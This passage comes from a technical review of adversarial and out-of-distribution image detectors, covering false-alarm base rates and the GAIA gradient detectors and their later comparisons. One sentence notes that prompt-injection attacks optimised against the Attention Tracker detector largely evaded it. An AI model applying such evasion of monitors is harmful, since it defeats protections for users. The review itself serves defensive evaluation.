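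Jha and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can manipulate either the prediction or the map, but argue that fooling both at once is harder. This is plausible, since every extra condition rules out some perturbations. But the attacks in their experiments didn't try to fool both, so the high detection rates don't show how much harder that is. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, missed far more attacks once researchers optimised them to evade it.

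Carlini urges researchers to find out why an attack fails before they credit the defence. The attack may have been badly configured, or gradient masking may have deprived it of useful gradients.

### Most alarms are false

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of these and raises false alarms on 9.9% of the rest, much like AmI's reported performance. It flags 900 adversarial inputs and 98,901 ordinary ones, so only 0.9% of the flagged inputs are adversarial.

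In general, if $\pi$ is the share of adversarial inputs, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

The next table applies this to reported results for the Carlini–Wagner attack, again with one adversarial input in 1,000.

| Detector | Detected | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking 0.4% of pixels, ImageNet | 97% | 33% | 0.3% |
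| ML-LOO, CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7% | 1% | 0.7% |
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86% | 1% | 7.9% |

Even in the best case, more than nine alarms in ten are false. For half of the alarms to be correct at a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help. A detector with many false alarms may still be useful if the next step is easy, such as asking for a second photograph, but not if a person has to investigate every case. All these figures hold only if the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

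### GAIA and unfamiliar images

Detecting out-of-distribution images is in one respect easier than detecting adversarial ones, because unfamiliar images usually arise by chance, not from an attacker. In *GAIA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that Grad-CAM maps of such images often made no sense, and looked for the cause in the gradients used to compute the maps. Grad-CAM takes gradients of the class scores with respect to the network's internal feature maps, not the pixels. Chen, Li and colleagues found two irregularities in these gradients and built a detector on each.

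GAIA-Z counts zeros. For a familiar image, many of the gradients are exactly zero, but for an unfamiliar one far fewer are. For each channel $k$ of a layer, with a grid of $W \times H$ cells, the detector computes the share of gradients that are not zero:

$$e_k = \frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \ne 0\Big\}\Big|$$

It then combines the channels of all layers into a single score, $\sqrt{\sum_k e_k^2}$. With three channels, shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 give a score of 0.3, while shares of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 give 1.1. A score above the threshold marks the image as unfamiliar.

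GAIA-A uses the average gradient of each channel, which is the weight Grad-CAM gives that channel. Unfamiliar images produce more extreme averages. The detector takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all classes, as the loss in *Right for the Right Reasons* does, and splits it into two parts. The first runs from an inner layer to the last feature map, and the second from there to the output. The score is the size of the first part's average divided by the square root of the size of the second's. On ImageNet, the full score let 37.4% of unfamiliar images through, compared with 56.7% for the first part alone.

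Neither detector needs training data or examples of unfamiliar images. The usual test sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measures the percentage of unfamiliar images that also pass (lower is better).

| Familiar data and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 18.0 | 18.8 | 37.1 |
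| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 29.1 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 38.6 | 36.3 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 52.9 | 37.4 | 32.2 |

GAIA did much better than the other methods on the small photographs, but on ImageNet a method that reshapes the network's activations did better. Results also varied widely around the averages. With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z let through 15% of house numbers but 87% of images from TinyImageNet, which are much more like the training data. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, only about 16% of alarms are correct even with the 3.3% result, because 5% of familiar images also raise an alarm.

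GAIA-Z has limited theoretical support. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that a feature gets no attribution if its derivative is zero throughout the analysis, but the detector checks the derivative at a single input, where saturation can hide a feature's importance. The theory also doesn't explain the observation that unfamiliar images produce fewer zeros.

They report that GAIA does worse on image transformers and blame the way transformers encode position. The activation function may be another reason, because ReLU produces exact zeros and the GELU common in transformers almost never does.

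### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later tests suggest that GAIA's success depends on how the network was trained. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared two CIFAR-100 networks, one pretrained on a large general dataset and the other trained from scratch. On the pretrained network, GAIA-A missed 69.8% of unfamiliar images on average and GAIA-Z missed 78.7%, while simply thresholding the model's highest class probability missed 69.0%.

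The paper's own method, GradPCA, let through 27.9%. It also uses gradients, but with respect to the network's weights, so it is not an attribution method. It averages the gradients for each class of training images and flags an input whose gradient points in a direction that these averages don't cover. An earlier method that uses similar regularities in the activations let through fewer, 23.1%.

The table shows how pretraining changes the percentage of house-number images that each method failed to flag. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis methods both measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

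| Method | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-A | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 14.0 | 64.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.1 | 64.8 |
| Highest class probability | 68.4 | 71.5 |

GAIA-A did about equally well on both networks. The distance methods did worse than GAIA-A on the network trained from scratch but better on the pretrained one. Seleznova and colleagues argue that methods which look for abnormal behaviour, including GAIA, suit networks trained from scratch, because general-purpose features suppress the abnormalities. Most developers now start from a pretrained network, so this counts against using GAIA in practice.

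Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, including GAIA-A, on skin-lesion photographs containing ink marks or colour charts that were absent from the classifier's training data. Most detectors detected artefacts better when their colour resembled a lesion's. For other colours, AUC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods based on internal features and 1.5 points for methods based on the output or the layer before it. The researchers place GAIA-A in the second group.

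The smaller drop gives little advantage. On the colour charts, none of the 13 methods in GAIA-A's group had an AUC above 0.77, while several feature-based methods exceeded 0.90 even for colours unlike a lesion.

Artefacts that detectors tend to miss can still reduce the classifier's accuracy, which fell by 20 points with purple ink and 9 with black ink. Anthony and colleagues reduced the gap between colours for several feature-based detectors by removing the directions in feature space that respond most to colour. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and the stronger version lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.
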